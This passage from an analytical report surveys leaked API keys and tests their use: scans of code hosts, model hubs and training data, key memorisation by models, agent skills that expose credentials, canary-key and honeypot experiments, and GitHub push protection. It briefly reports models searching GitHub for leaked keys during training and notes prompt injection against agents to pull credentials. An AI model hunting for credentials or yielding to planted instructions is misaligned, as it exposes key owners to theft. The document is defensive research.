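These scans are strong evidence that working keys are common in public code and that many stay there for years. They offer much less evidence about what happened to the keys afterwards, and Zimmermann and Apiiro do not say whether anyone had used the ones they found. Most scanners only check whether a service accepts a key, so their counts don't distinguish a key to an empty test account from one to a company's customer records.

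Some researchers also checked what the working keys gave access to. In its AWS study, Truffle Security found hundreds with full administrative rights. Steer followed one AWS key to a storage bucket of internal employment documents, including disciplinary files. Steer also found many unauthorised files and buckets in the exposed storage, which suggests that intruders with write access had been there first, though the post does not establish how they got in. The clearest evidence of theft comes from a 2024 investigation by the security company Sysdig, which NHIMG cites. Thieves had taken more than 15,000 cloud credentials from exposed Git configuration files, so criminals were also running scans.

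Warnings have had mixed results. GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to the certificates that secure websites, and GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations. Fewer than 10% responded, and the keys became useless only after the issuing authorities revoked the certificates. Zimmermann notified the most affected service providers, not the developers, and had confirmed no revocations when he published. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), an academic scan of 10 million popular websites, reported that owners removed about half of the exposed credentials within two weeks of the researchers' warnings.

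Like many of the case reports, most of these counts come from companies that sell scanners or related services. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* rightly calls GitGuardian's figure "a vendor measurement, not a census". The sales motive is most likely to affect which number goes in the headline, such as a yearly average that hides a recovery by December. The academic scan in *Keys on Doormats* also found 1,748 working keys for just 14 services.

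Marshall's bounties give a rough idea of what owners thought the keys were worth. He earned more than $10,000 from the Bitbucket scan, and *Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets* reports more than $9,000 from the GitLab one. Together, the bounties come to about 80 cents for each working secret. Many owners probably had no bounty programme, and some of the keys probably opened nothing that anyone would pay to protect.

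## Scans of model-sharing sites and training datasets

Machine learning developers also publish secrets in places that scans of ordinary code repositories do not cover. Model hubs host running applications as well as code. Training datasets contain copies of other people's code, web pages and chatbot conversations, including any keys in them. Developers have also recently begun to share agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents.

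### Applications on model hubs

For their study of hub applications, Gu and colleagues collected 938,602 applications from Hugging Face, 25,340 from Replicate and 8,604 from the Chinese hub ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025. For about three quarters of them, the researchers could also download the container image, which packages an application's code with the other software and files it needs to run. They ran a secret scanner over every text file in the code and the images. To find leaks in logs, they checked whether each application's code could pass a secret to a command that writes to the log.

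The scanner found 3,418 different tokens in the files of 4,846 applications, about one application in 200. The most common were 662 RSA private keys, which servers and developers use to prove their identity, followed by 145 keys for Alibaba's cloud and 125 for Hugging Face. Gu and colleagues do not report how many tokens still worked, so this total cannot be compared with the counts of live credentials on GitHub and Gitee. The RSA keys probably include some that programmers generated for tests and that give no access to anything.

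| | Hugging Face | ModelScope | Replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 2,934 tokens in 3,209 applications | 197 tokens in 191 applications | No public source repositories |
| Container images | 357 tokens | None reported | 393 tokens |
| Logs | 936 applications flagged; 94 of 500 checked by hand leaked | Only owners can read logs | No confirmed leaks in 3,772 applications |

The tokens in code and images add up to 3,881, so some must appear in more than one place.

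If the 500 hand-checked applications are typical, about 180 of the 936 really leaked a secret into a log, a small share of the 132,853 Hugging Face applications that use the hub's settings page for secrets. The leaked secrets were most often keys for AI models, cloud services and databases. The researchers rejected cases in which an application logged only the first few characters of a key, which seems right. They also rejected some cases in which an application printed the key only after a call to another service failed. Such failures do happen, so the true number may be a little higher.

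Some logs also capture visitors' secrets. The researchers found 9,372 applications that log what users type, and 138 of these appeared to log credentials, such as a visitor's own OpenAI key. The 138 is an estimate, because the researchers used a language model to identify these applications from the names and labels of their input fields, not from the logs themselves.

### Tokens inherited from someone else's image

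Developers usually build a container image by adding their own files to a base image that somebody else has prepared. If the base image contains a token, every image built on it contains the token too, even though the later developers did not put it there.

Gu and colleagues found that one of Replicate's official applications held an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account, and that the images of 76 other applications contained the same token. The official application was a tool for training models. When a customer trains a model with it, Replicate creates a new application under the customer's account and copies the tool's code into it. This is probably how the token spread, though the study discusses the case together with base images.

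The 76 copies were in applications whose owners had no reason to look for the token and could not revoke it. Replicate could disable all 77 copies only by revoking the token at Hugging Face. Gu and colleagues reported exposed tokens to Replicate, but they do not say whether this token allowed changes to the team's models or when it stopped working.

A careless default can spread in the same way. AutoTrain, Hugging Face's official training application, logs web requests in full, and some of those requests contain temporary access tokens. The study counts 32,678 public copies of AutoTrain but only 23,533 duplicated applications on all of Hugging Face, so at least one figure must be wrong or the two were counted differently. The logged tokens are most dangerous when a developer has switched on remote editing, because an outsider could then change the application. The study found 15 applications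 in that position.

### What the hubs' own checks missed

Hugging Face searches for secrets with TruffleHog, a scanner made by Truffle Security. The company's *TruffleHog partners with Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets* explains that Hugging Face stores models, datasets and applications as Git repositories, so people leak keys there much as they do on GitHub. According to Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Hugging Face scans every upload to a public repository and emails the author when it finds a working secret.

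Gu and colleagues found 2,934 tokens in Hugging Face source code, but this does not necessarily show the "significant detection gaps" they infer from it. Hugging Face emails the author a warning but does not remove the file, so an outsider cannot tell whether the scanner missed a token or its owner ignored the email. Other tokens may have triggered no email because they no longer worked. Ayrey, whose company makes the scanner, writes that the share of people who act on the warnings is "well short of 100%".

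A scan of uploaded code cannot find a token inside a base image that the developer took from another site. Hugging Face masks its own tokens in logs but not those of other companies, and Gu and colleagues found no effective masking on the other two hubs. By contrast, GitHub's build service automatically hides secrets that a developer has registered with it.

Hugging Face also automatically revokes its own tokens when they appear in a public repository, but only for organisations on its Enterprise plan, which are the customers most likely to have a security team already.

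Hugging Face fixed several of the flaws that Gu and colleagues reported and paid them $2,369 in bounties. It had not yet closed public access to the logs when they wrote the paper. The researchers sent 643 emails to the owners of affected applications but do not report how many owners removed or revoked a secret.

### Working keys in training data

Truffle Security scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, about 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files. Ayrey reports 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. The scan finished without errors for about 670,000 of the 815,000 dataset repositories, so the total is probably higher. Fewer than one dataset in 100 contained a working credential, but those that did included some of the best-known collections for training open models.

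Most of the keys belonged to developers who had leaked them on GitHub or a web page, not to the people who published the datasets. Programs that collect pages in bulk had copied the keys into the datasets. The Stack and its derivatives, a family of GitHub copies whose third version Truffle Security scanned separately, held 51,571 of the working keys. The Hugging Face total therefore overlaps with the GitHub totals, so adding them would count many keys twice.

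The scan found 787 working Hugging Face tokens, 237 of which had write access. Of those the company could trace, about 700 had come from somewhere else and 63 were the publisher's own, left in a notebook, cache file or backup. These 63 matter more than their number suggests, because an outsider could use one with write access to alter the dataset that contained it. Lasso had found such tokens in public code in 2023.

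The keys varied widely in value. Half of the MongoDB databases held less than 2.8 megabytes, and many had names that suggest tutorials and side projects, but the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. Truffle Security also found 349 GitHub tokens, 223 of which could be used to change code. The Amazon keys it found belonged to accounts with at least 51.7 terabytes in storage buckets that their owners had closed to the public. The company checked sizes and permissions without opening files, so it could not tell how sensitive the contents were.

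Ayrey writes in the post that one secret gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information on about 3.7% of the world's population, roughly 300 million people. Ayrey also writes that the researchers read no stored data, and promises details later, so it is unclear how they arrived at the estimate.

The other claim is that the risk is "at least $920,000 a year in stolen AI inference". This figure is 768 working OpenAI and Anthropic keys multiplied by $100, the lowest default monthly spending limit, and then by 12 months. Thieves might not be able to spend that much, because some accounts may have no credit or payment card attached, and owners would presumably notice some of the bills within the year. The figure is an estimate based on stated assumptions, and nobody measured any theft.

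Chatbot conversations are a newer source of leaks because researchers publish collections of them, including any code that users pasted in. Truffle Security traced a Brazilian lending company's working Amazon key to a published set of a million conversations. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of conversations about code, found real secrets in 111 of them by manual inspection. API keys appeared in 84 conversations, but only 34 of the keys were different because some users had pasted the same one repeatedly. Some of the keys still worked, so the researchers withheld the list.

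Truffle Security had earlier scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many AI developers train on. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reports 11,908 working secrets in the December 2024 archive. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one in every 1,000. The title overstates the evidence, because Leon did not have DeepSeek's dataset. DeepSeek has trained on Common Crawl, but the December archive was probably too recent for the models that made the company famous in January 2025.

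Keys for the mailing-list service Mailchimp leaked most often, with nearly 1,500 different ones in the code of web pages. One key for Walk Score, which rates how walkable neighbourhoods are, appeared 57,029 times. Some software firms had used the same key on many clients' websites.

### Old leaks that outlast the original page

A leaked credential can remain in a dataset that anyone can download and search, even if the website owner deletes the original page or the developer makes the repository private. Other people then filter the dataset, combine it with other data and publish the result under a new name. In the Hugging Face scan, 44% of the working keys were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in ten or more.

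The most widely copied key belonged to an account at Infura, a company that connects programs to blockchains. Someone pasted it into a ChatGPT conversation that ended up in a collection called WildChat, and the key spread to 1,131 datasets. Revoking the key disables every copy. Ayrey acknowledges this later in the post, but first writes, misleadingly, that revoking it at the source "does nothing about the other 1,130 copies".

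Ayrey also contrasts datasets with Git, where a developer can supposedly remove a secret by rewriting the history. Leon, at the same company, had shown in 2024 that a secret often remains accessible on GitHub after such a rewrite. Secrets are harder to remove from datasets mainly because many unconnected people hold copies, and nobody can ask them all to delete one line.

The keys' owners are also hard to reach. Most do not know that their key is in a dataset, and many do not know what a training dataset is. In the Common Crawl scan, Leon therefore contacted the service providers whose customers had leaked the most keys, and these providers together revoked or replaced several thousand. This worked much better than GitGuardian's emails to certificate owners. Ayrey reports taking the same approach for Hugging Face but does not say how many keys were revoked.

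### Keys that models learn

The second risk is that a model trained on such data may reproduce the keys. While learning to predict text, a language model can memorize some passages word for word. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that this happens more in larger models and with text that is repeated in the training data. Copying a key into many datasets could therefore make a model more likely to memorize it, although developers can remove duplicates before training.

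Nie and colleagues tested five open code models on 1,200 public files that had contained secrets and obtained 1,076 real secrets. They counted a secret as real if the service accepted it or they found it in public code, so the number of working keys is smaller. The models also generated many keys in the right format that belonged to nobody.

The test overstates the practical danger in two ways. The researchers gave the models the lines just before each secret, and an outsider who has those lines can usually read the secret in the same file. Several of the six types of secret were also of little use to a thief. One was a Stripe key for test payments, and two were account identifiers that do not work without a matching secret.

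*Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that an outsider can only query. In a controlled test, the researchers further trained three small open models on programs containing keys they had created, 100 for each of five services. Simple queries recovered on average 28 to 44 of every 100 keys, depending on the model, and the researchers' own method recovered 35 to 49. But the models had seen only 100 programs for each service, and a key in one file among billions would be much harder to recover.

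The same researchers also tested three deployed models and show six keys that the models produced, three from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. They found all six in public code on GitHub. This is good evidence that the models had learned real keys, because strings of that length would not match by chance. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not check whether the keys worked. They also do not say how many attempts they made, so the success rate is unknown. A thief could have found these six keys on GitHub without any model. The risk would be greater for a key that its owner had removed from public view but never revoked.

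Models can reproduce keys, but there is little evidence on how often this exposes a working one. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which reports an experiment with invented codes in training data, warns against using its results to estimate the risk for real private records. It adds that another query might still recover a code that the experiment failed to recover. None of these studies describes a thief getting a working key from a model.

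### The habit of writing keys into code

A model may also learn to write keys directly into code, even if it does not repeat any particular key. A user given such code may replace the example key with a real one.

Models do write credentials directly into code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports 82 instances of plaintext usernames, passwords and keys in the programs it examined. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), embedded credentials made up 7.2% of the weaknesses found in Python code and 27.8% of those found in Java code. The share of programs that contained credentials may be different.

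It is less certain that models picked up the habit from leaked keys. Leon thinks the exposure likely contributes and points out that training does not distinguish working keys from dummies, so even harmless examples in tutorials would teach the same practice. But Leon acknowledges that other data, later training and the user's prompt affect the output. A convincing test would train two otherwise identical models, one on data without embedded keys, and compare their code. Truffle Security did not attempt this in either scan. The habit may also be correctable, since the leak rate GitGuardian measured for commits made with Claude Code had fallen to the human level by December 2025.

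### Secrets in agent skills

An agent skill combines plain-language instructions for the agent's model with scripts that the agent runs. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled a tenth of the 170,226 skills listed on the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026. They searched the skills' descriptions and scripts for signs of credential handling and ran 3,156 suspicious skills in an isolated environment with fake credentials. They then manually reviewed the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously.

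Of the 17,022 skills, 520 (3.1%) had confirmed problems. Eighty-three were malicious, and the other 437 were the result of carelessness. Only 107 contained a key or password that the developer had published. Most of the other problem skills endangered the person who installed them.

The usual cause, found in 352 skills, was a leftover line of code that prints a credential so the developer can check it. Ordinarily the printed text appears in a window and does little harm, but agent software passes it to the model as part of the conversation. An outsider who can question the agent, or who plants instructions in a web page it reads, may then be able to obtain the credential. If the model runs on another company's servers, the credential also leaves the user's computer, and that company may store it if it keeps samples of prompts, as Together AI did.

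Scanners built for code have trouble with skills, partly because a skill can include a password in plain language. In a program, a password usually appears in quotation marks after a name such as "password", which gives the scanner a pattern to match. In a skill, a developer can tell the agent in an ordinary sentence to log in with a certain username and password. Keys with a recognisable format, however, are as easy to find in a sentence as in code.

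Loosening the rules produces false alarms, because instructions often mention keys and passwords for innocent reasons. Such words appeared in the descriptions of 4,127 skills, but only 309 (7%) still looked suspicious after the researchers considered the surrounding sentences. For the scripts, 43% remained after a similar step. Searching files for secrets also misses skills that print the user's credential, because the published files contain no secret and the leak occurs only when someone runs the skill.

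Chen and colleagues' figures cast doubt on their claim that 76.3% of the cases can be detected only by analysing the description and the code together. This group has 397 skills, but the first search flagged the descriptions of only 309 skills in total, so it must have picked out at least 88 of the 397 from their code alone. The description was probably most useful for judging whether sending a credential somewhere was part of the skill's advertised job. The researchers argue that existing scanners have a blind spot, but they did not run any on the skills to measure it. Their own search skipped comments and documentation inside the scripts and would have missed a password there.

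About 72% of the cases with published credentials came from projects whose commit messages mention an AI coding assistant. The researchers suggest that such assistants spread insecure habits. But people who write skills for AI agents are likely to use AI assistants for most of their work, so the figure may only reflect how common the assistants are. The study does not give the equivalent percentage for skills without a leak.

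SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills after the researchers reported them. The study is inconsistent about published credentials. It gives a repair rate of 91.6%, which would be 98 of the 107 skills, but also reports that all 107 repositories removed their credentials. More than 50 forks still contained credentials that the original repositories had deleted. The study does not report how many developers also revoked the credentials.

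## Experiments with planted keys

Scans count leaked keys that still work but rarely show who takes them, so researchers publish decoy keys, called canary credentials. Each decoy belongs to an empty account or to a user with no permissions. When someone uses it, an alarm records the time, the internet address and what the finder tried to do.

The researcher puts each canary in only one place. If the same key were in both a repository and a server's settings file, an alarm would show that one of them had leaked but not which.

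An alarm doesn't prove that a criminal found the key, because some secret scanners test the keys they find, which would also set off the alarm. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its models had searched GitHub for leaked keys during training (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*). It notified affected owners, including the email service Mailinator (Kenst, 2026, *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own*).

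### Two clocks

People discussing how fast thieves act often confuse two intervals: the time from a key's publication to its theft, and the time from its theft to its first use. An owner who notices the mistake at once has both intervals in which to revoke the key, but only the second if they learn of it when the key is stolen.

The owner of a file on a public code host usually can't see who has read it, so an experiment with keys planted there measures the two intervals added together. To measure the second interval alone, researchers need a server that logs every visitor.

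### Keys on decoy web servers

Bob Rudis, a security researcher who posts as hrbrmstr, and Glenn Thorpe run a small group of honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. In August 2026 the servers offered visitors settings files that appeared to contain AWS keys. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, reports that on 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys. Ten seconds later it was trying them on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers run AI models. It sent 19 requests to the cheapest text-generating model Amazon sells, and AWS refused them all.

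Over six days, machines that behaved the same way, all rented from Google Cloud, collected 53 sets of keys according to the post's summary, or 52 according to its main text. hrbrmstr can't tell whether one person ran the machines or several people shared a program.

The post's summary says the thief tried the keys within ten seconds of each theft, but the main text documents that interval for only two runs, on 29 August and 3 September. The August run is better evidence, because the machine that used a key on 3 September never appeared in the honeypots' own logs. In both cases hrbrmstr counts from when the system issued the key, which seems to be when the server sent it to the thief, so the ten seconds appear to measure the time from theft to first use. The post does not say how long the files had been online before the first theft.

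The stolen canaries were temporary credentials, but expiry gives little protection when a server gives an attacker a fresh key and the attacker's program uses it ten seconds later. Replacing keys every night would also be far too slow to prevent this.

A second operator tried planted keys on 3 September, from machines that had not collected any. Either this operator had collected the keys with other machines, or somebody had passed them on. The operator made 34 requests in one second, mostly to find out how many emails and text messages the account could send, presumably to use it for spam or fraud.

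### Two million prompts, each with its own secrets

The largest experiment with planted keys looked for leaks in prompts instead of public files. Companies often use AI models through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many inference providers, the companies that run the models. Some providers pass the request on to another company. Every company along the way can read the prompt and the response, including any key a programmer pasted in.

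Between July and November 2026, HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained links and credentials that existed nowhere else, including AWS keys for empty accounts. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

If someone used a key, Moore's team could look up the prompt that had contained it, along with the model, the router and the privacy setting. But that did not always show which company had leaked the prompt, because a router may hide the companies behind it. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how the team traced the path that requests took. Some requests included a link to an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its address. Others contained small errors, and each router wrapped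 the next system's error message in its own, which exposed the chain of systems. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system that the team could not identify.

The evidence in the largest breach was simpler because the team had sent each of a couple of hundred AWS keys only once, and only to one provider. When an intruder used the keys, that provider was the obvious source.

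**Compromised providers.** Attackers were stealing data from at least three companies that host models. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request the team sent during a few short periods in late October. Some of these requests had been rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived at the provider.

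In the other two breaches, the stolen requests reportedly included some marked for zero data retention. KBY Technologies argues that this setting could not have protected requests copied as they arrived. That is right if Dragos's inference is correct, but the inference concerns the largest breach, not these two. In these two, the providers may have been storing prompts they had promised not to keep, or the attacker may have copied the prompts in transit.

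Keys sent to two of the providers were used together, almost immediately, from a single rented server, so one attacker had probably broken into both. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post, relays Moore's account that the attackers often tested keys within hours, then listed storage, searched for more secrets and tried to create their own user accounts, which would have let them return after the owner revoked the original key. They made tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

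On one open marketplace for access to AI models, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers set low prices, turned on request logging and read customers' requests, which they received without having to break into anything. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them into a Dragos test server by hand. Dragos also found a router that was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without its customers' knowledge. The router's operator later told Dragos that this had stopped.

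**Ignored retention settings.** A Chinese AI company that Dragos does not name opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. It opened the links in about two thirds of the requests that asked for no data collection or zero data retention. Links were also opened when the team reached the models through American hosting companies.

Opening a link is weaker evidence of misuse than trying a key, because an automated security check might open links. Such a check is a less likely explanation in one case. Twenty-four days after the team sent a prompt containing a secret link, someone posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link. KBY Technologies concludes that the person who posted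 the link had a stored copy of the full prompt, but that person would have needed only a stored copy of the link.

American companies also revisited links. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos*, a German news article, that one large provider opened a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### How OpenRouter and the providers replied

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It had also withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses where a provider offers a particular model), some because researchers had flagged them and others as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and that it was adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously.

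OpenRouter has not named the three providers it removed, and Dragos has not named the three it found compromised. Neither has said whether they are the same companies. Customers therefore can't easily tell whether a breach affected them, unless OpenRouter has written to them or the provider has published its own account.

OpenRouter lists three such accounts, including one from Together AI, whose stored prompts leaked through a published credential. Phala disclosed that an attacker had taken over an inference server running without its full security protections and could read requests as the server processed them. According to Cornelißen, this affected requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter from 21 October to 8 November. That period overlaps with the largest breach Dragos found, but the companies have not publicly connected the two.

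The third provider, Novita, said a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to the official service of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. Novita warned that third parties might have read or stored the requests. It gave no dates, so a customer can't tell which keys to replace.

MiniMax published its own explanation on 24 November, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). It said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. MiniMax has turned this off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed, and has deleted the stored links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the opened links.

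If MiniMax is the company in that case, this would explain why a computer opened links, but not why devices belonging to six people in two cities would open one. Dragos has not said that it is.

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, gave the most cautious advice. It told customers who had used three of them on its platform to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and revoke it. Customers can do this without knowing exactly what happened at each company. Choosing zero retention in a router's settings is still worthwhile, but it binds only the first company to receive the request.

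### How quickly thieves try a key

GitHub claims that attackers typically exploit exposed secrets within seconds. The honeypot study doesn't confirm this, because its ten seconds start at the theft, not at publication. An earlier experiment tested the claim better, by deliberately leaking working AWS keys with limited permissions. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that the first attempts to explore what the keys could do came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the fastest. It also mentions other research in which thieves took canaries within seconds or minutes on popular platforms, so GitHub may be right about some keys, but "typically" seems too strong.

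| Experiment | Where the bait was | What the researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hrbrmstr | Files on decoy web servers | Theft to first use | Ten seconds, in two runs |
| Entro Security | Deliberate public leaks | Leak to first attempt | 17 minutes on average; nine at the fastest |
| Moore | Prompts sent to AI providers | Sending or theft to first test | Within hours for some keys |

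The rows measure different things, so they do not show that thieves are slower in one place than another. A stolen prompt would plausibly take longer to exploit than a settings file, because the thief first has to find the key in a large amount of text. The attacker who stole keys through LiteLLM's October release was likewise testing them within about four and a half hours.

Entro Security's figures are the most useful of these to a key's owner because they measure time from the moment the key leaks. An engineer who revokes a key an hour or two after committing it is probably too late.

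The speed of discovery also depends on whether anyone is already looking. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that imitated misconfigured AI model servers. The first malicious request took up to five hours to arrive, but within a week visits were coming from 700 to 1,000 different addresses each day. These servers offered free use of a model rather than a key, so their timing allows only a rough comparison with planted keys.

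### What the thieves wanted

The honeypot study is good evidence that some thieves would rather run AI models than take data. The August collector had AWS keys that might have opened storage buckets, but every request hrbrmstr lists from it was an attempt to run a model.

hrbrmstr suggests three explanations. The thief may have been checking that the keys worked before selling them, may have wanted to run models without paying, or may have been finding out what else the keys allowed. All three fit the evidence, because AWS refused every request and so nobody saw what the thief would have done next. The choice of the cheapest model seems to favour a test, since someone who isn't paying has little reason to save money. But a thief might also choose a cheap model to get more use from an account before it reaches a spending limit.

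Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that Pillar Security, an AI security company, observed through honeypots. One part of the campaign searched the internet for exposed AI services, another tested them, and a marketplace then sold access to more than 30 model providers at reduced prices. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day.

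Lenhard's results also suggest that many visitors were checking what the decoys offered. Only about 6% of the 11,312 addresses that contacted the decoys ever sent a request for a model to generate something. Roughly three quarters of all requests were for information such as lists of available models and software versions. Some of these visitors may have been researchers conducting surveys, but a seller would need the same information.

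Other thieves use stolen keys to run AI models. Permiso Security's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes attacks that used exposed AWS keys. In one campaign, Permiso captured the full prompts and responses, which showed that the attacker was running a sexual role-play chat service on the victim's account.

The Dragos experiment links this trade to the theft of prompts. According to Cornelißen, Dragos says some of the cheap capacity on reseller marketplaces runs on stolen keys. A company that buys this capacity may therefore be sending its prompts to a seller who searches them for more keys and runs them through another victim's account.

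The attackers Dragos observed tried to enable AI models on the accounts for LLMjacking, but they also looked for files and further secrets. A thief who starts by running models at an AI company's expense may therefore also look for its training data.

### Where a decoy stops being useful

Planted keys prove that thieves are searching and can show how fast they act. But a decoy gives no access to real data or models, so it can't measure how much thieves take. The AWS accounts in Dragos's prompts were empty, so when the attackers listed the storage there, they found no training data to copy or model to alter.

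A working key can take an attacker much further than a canary, which would have recorded only the first few attempts in a real intrusion that Sysdig investigated. The attacker found valid test credentials in public storage buckets and used them to get into a company's AWS account. The attacker then gained higher permissions, moved through 19 AWS identities, ran AI models at the company's expense and started machines with graphics processors to train models.

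hrbrmstr writes that a thief can't tell a canary from a real key. That may be true before the first attempt, but AWS's refusals in this study named a rule ending in "DenyAll", which would make an attentive thief suspicious. By then the alarm has gone off, so the canary has still done its job for a defender. For a researcher it is more of a problem, because careful thieves may leave early or learn to avoid similar keys, and the results will then describe mostly the careless ones.

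A canary key that is never used is even harder to interpret. Someone may have read the file or prompt and ignored the key, as a thief might if they wanted only the text of customers' conversations. Dragos's count of three compromised providers is therefore a minimum. It also can't be used to calculate a rate for the industry, because Dragos has not published how many providers it tested or how many prompts it sent to each.

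The providers were also handling real customers' requests at the time. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that, according to Dragos, the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too. Dragos could not tell from the canaries how many requests were copied or whose they were.

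## Tests of tools that block or find leaked keys

Thieves sometimes try a leaked key within minutes, so blocking the upload is more useful than reporting the leak afterwards. GitHub's push protection is the obvious tool to examine because GitHub applies it by default to uploads to public repositories.

### How push protection works

When a developer uploads commits, GitHub compares them with a list of known key formats before accepting them. If a string matches, GitHub stops the upload. The developer can then remove the secret, or declare it safe and upload it anyway. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* adds that developers can turn the check off entirely in their account settings.

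According to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*, bypassing the block raises an alert in the repository's security tab. This is useful in a company where somebody reads the alerts, but in a personal repository the only reader is usually the person who bypassed the block.

False alarms interrupt work, and developers who see too many may start to bypass the check without reading the warning. GitHub therefore blocks only formats it can identify with confidence. Its list has 532 patterns, but some only trigger an alert after the upload. If a service has changed its key format, push protection covers only the most recent versions, so an older key that still works may get through. GitHub blocks private keys and database connection strings only if an organisation turns on those patterns.

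The free default check also covers only public repositories. Companies have to pay to check private ones, where GitGuardian found secrets far more often.

### Before and after February 2024

GitHub made alerts about leaked secrets free for all public repositories on 28 February 2023. That May, it began offering push protection, which blocks pushes that contain secrets, as an option, and on 29 February 2024 it began turning it on by default. Truffle Security used these dates to sort the 543,699 working keys from its scan of The Stack v3.

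| When the file last changed | GitHub's protection | Working keys | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the end of February 2023 | No free alerts for all public repositories | 245,959 | 45.2% |
| March 2023 to February 2024 | Free alerts; push protection optional | 97,897 | 18.0% |
| March 2024 to August 2025 | Push protection on by default | 199,843 | 36.8% |

The last row is not evidence that the block failed, because it covers 17 months, compared with 12 in the row above, and developers were publishing more code each year. It also includes keys that GitHub never tried to block. Truffle Security writes that these keys still worked "more than two years later", but that is true only of the earliest ones. A key from June 2025 was 13 months old when tested.

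The rate for keys that GitHub recognises is a better measure. Linuxiac's *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active* (2026) reports that this rate fell by about 53% in the 12 months around the change. The rate for all keys together was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2023.

This difference supports Truffle Security's view that the block caused the fall. If developers had simply become more careful, they would have leaked fewer database passwords too. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2025* (2025) likewise found that push protection reduced leaks of some keys but did not affect leaks of credentials for MySQL and MongoDB, two common databases.

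Other changes could explain part of the fall. Many of the keys that GitHub recognises come from issuers that it also alerts to leaks. Truffle Security's totals include only keys that still worked in 2026. If the 53% does too, issuers could have lowered it by revoking more keys, even if developers leaked as many as before. Developers were also adopting new AI services, whose keys are much more likely to get past push protection, according to GitGuardian. When a developer moves to such a service, GitHub may accept a leak that it would previously have blocked.

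Two other problems probably make the block look less effective than it was. Some developers had turned it on in 2023, so part of its effect came before it became the default. Truffle Security's dating method also counts some older leaks as recent because someone edited the file after the block was on.

"Roughly halved" is therefore a reasonable estimate, but no experiment has confirmed it. GitHub could make a better estimate from its own records, since it knows how many uploads it stopped and how often developers bypassed the block. It has said that it blocks several secrets every minute and that more than 39 million leaked across its site in 2024. Five a minute would be about 2.6 million a year, far fewer than the number that leaked, though the 39 million may include secrets in private repositories where the block was not in use.

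Truffle Security found that 51.8% of all the working keys were in formats that GitHub doesn't block by default in public repositories. This share covers keys of every age, so it doesn't show how many of the 199,843 recent keys the block missed. The other 48.2%, about 262,000 keys, are of types that GitHub does block, including Google Cloud service account keys, the largest group in the scan. Developers must have leaked these before the block applied to them, bypassed it, turned it off, or used an older version of the key.

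### One format for two kinds of Google key

GitHub includes Google API keys on its list but does not block them, because a Maps key that belongs in a public web page looks the same as a key for the Gemini models. For more than a decade, Google told developers that these keys were not secrets.

In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon explains how a harmless key could become a secret without anyone changing it. A developer creates a key for a map and publishes it on a website. By default, the key works with every service active in the project. Three years later, a colleague activates Gemini for a prototype. The published key can now run AI models at the company's expense and open files the company has uploaded to Gemini. Google did not warn the owner when this happened.

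Leon found 2,863 such keys in the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the public web archive. Some belonged to Google, including one that had been on a product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Push protection could not have identified these keys as dangerous, because they were harmless when developers published them. A scanner can test whether a key works with Gemini, but the result may be out of date the next day.

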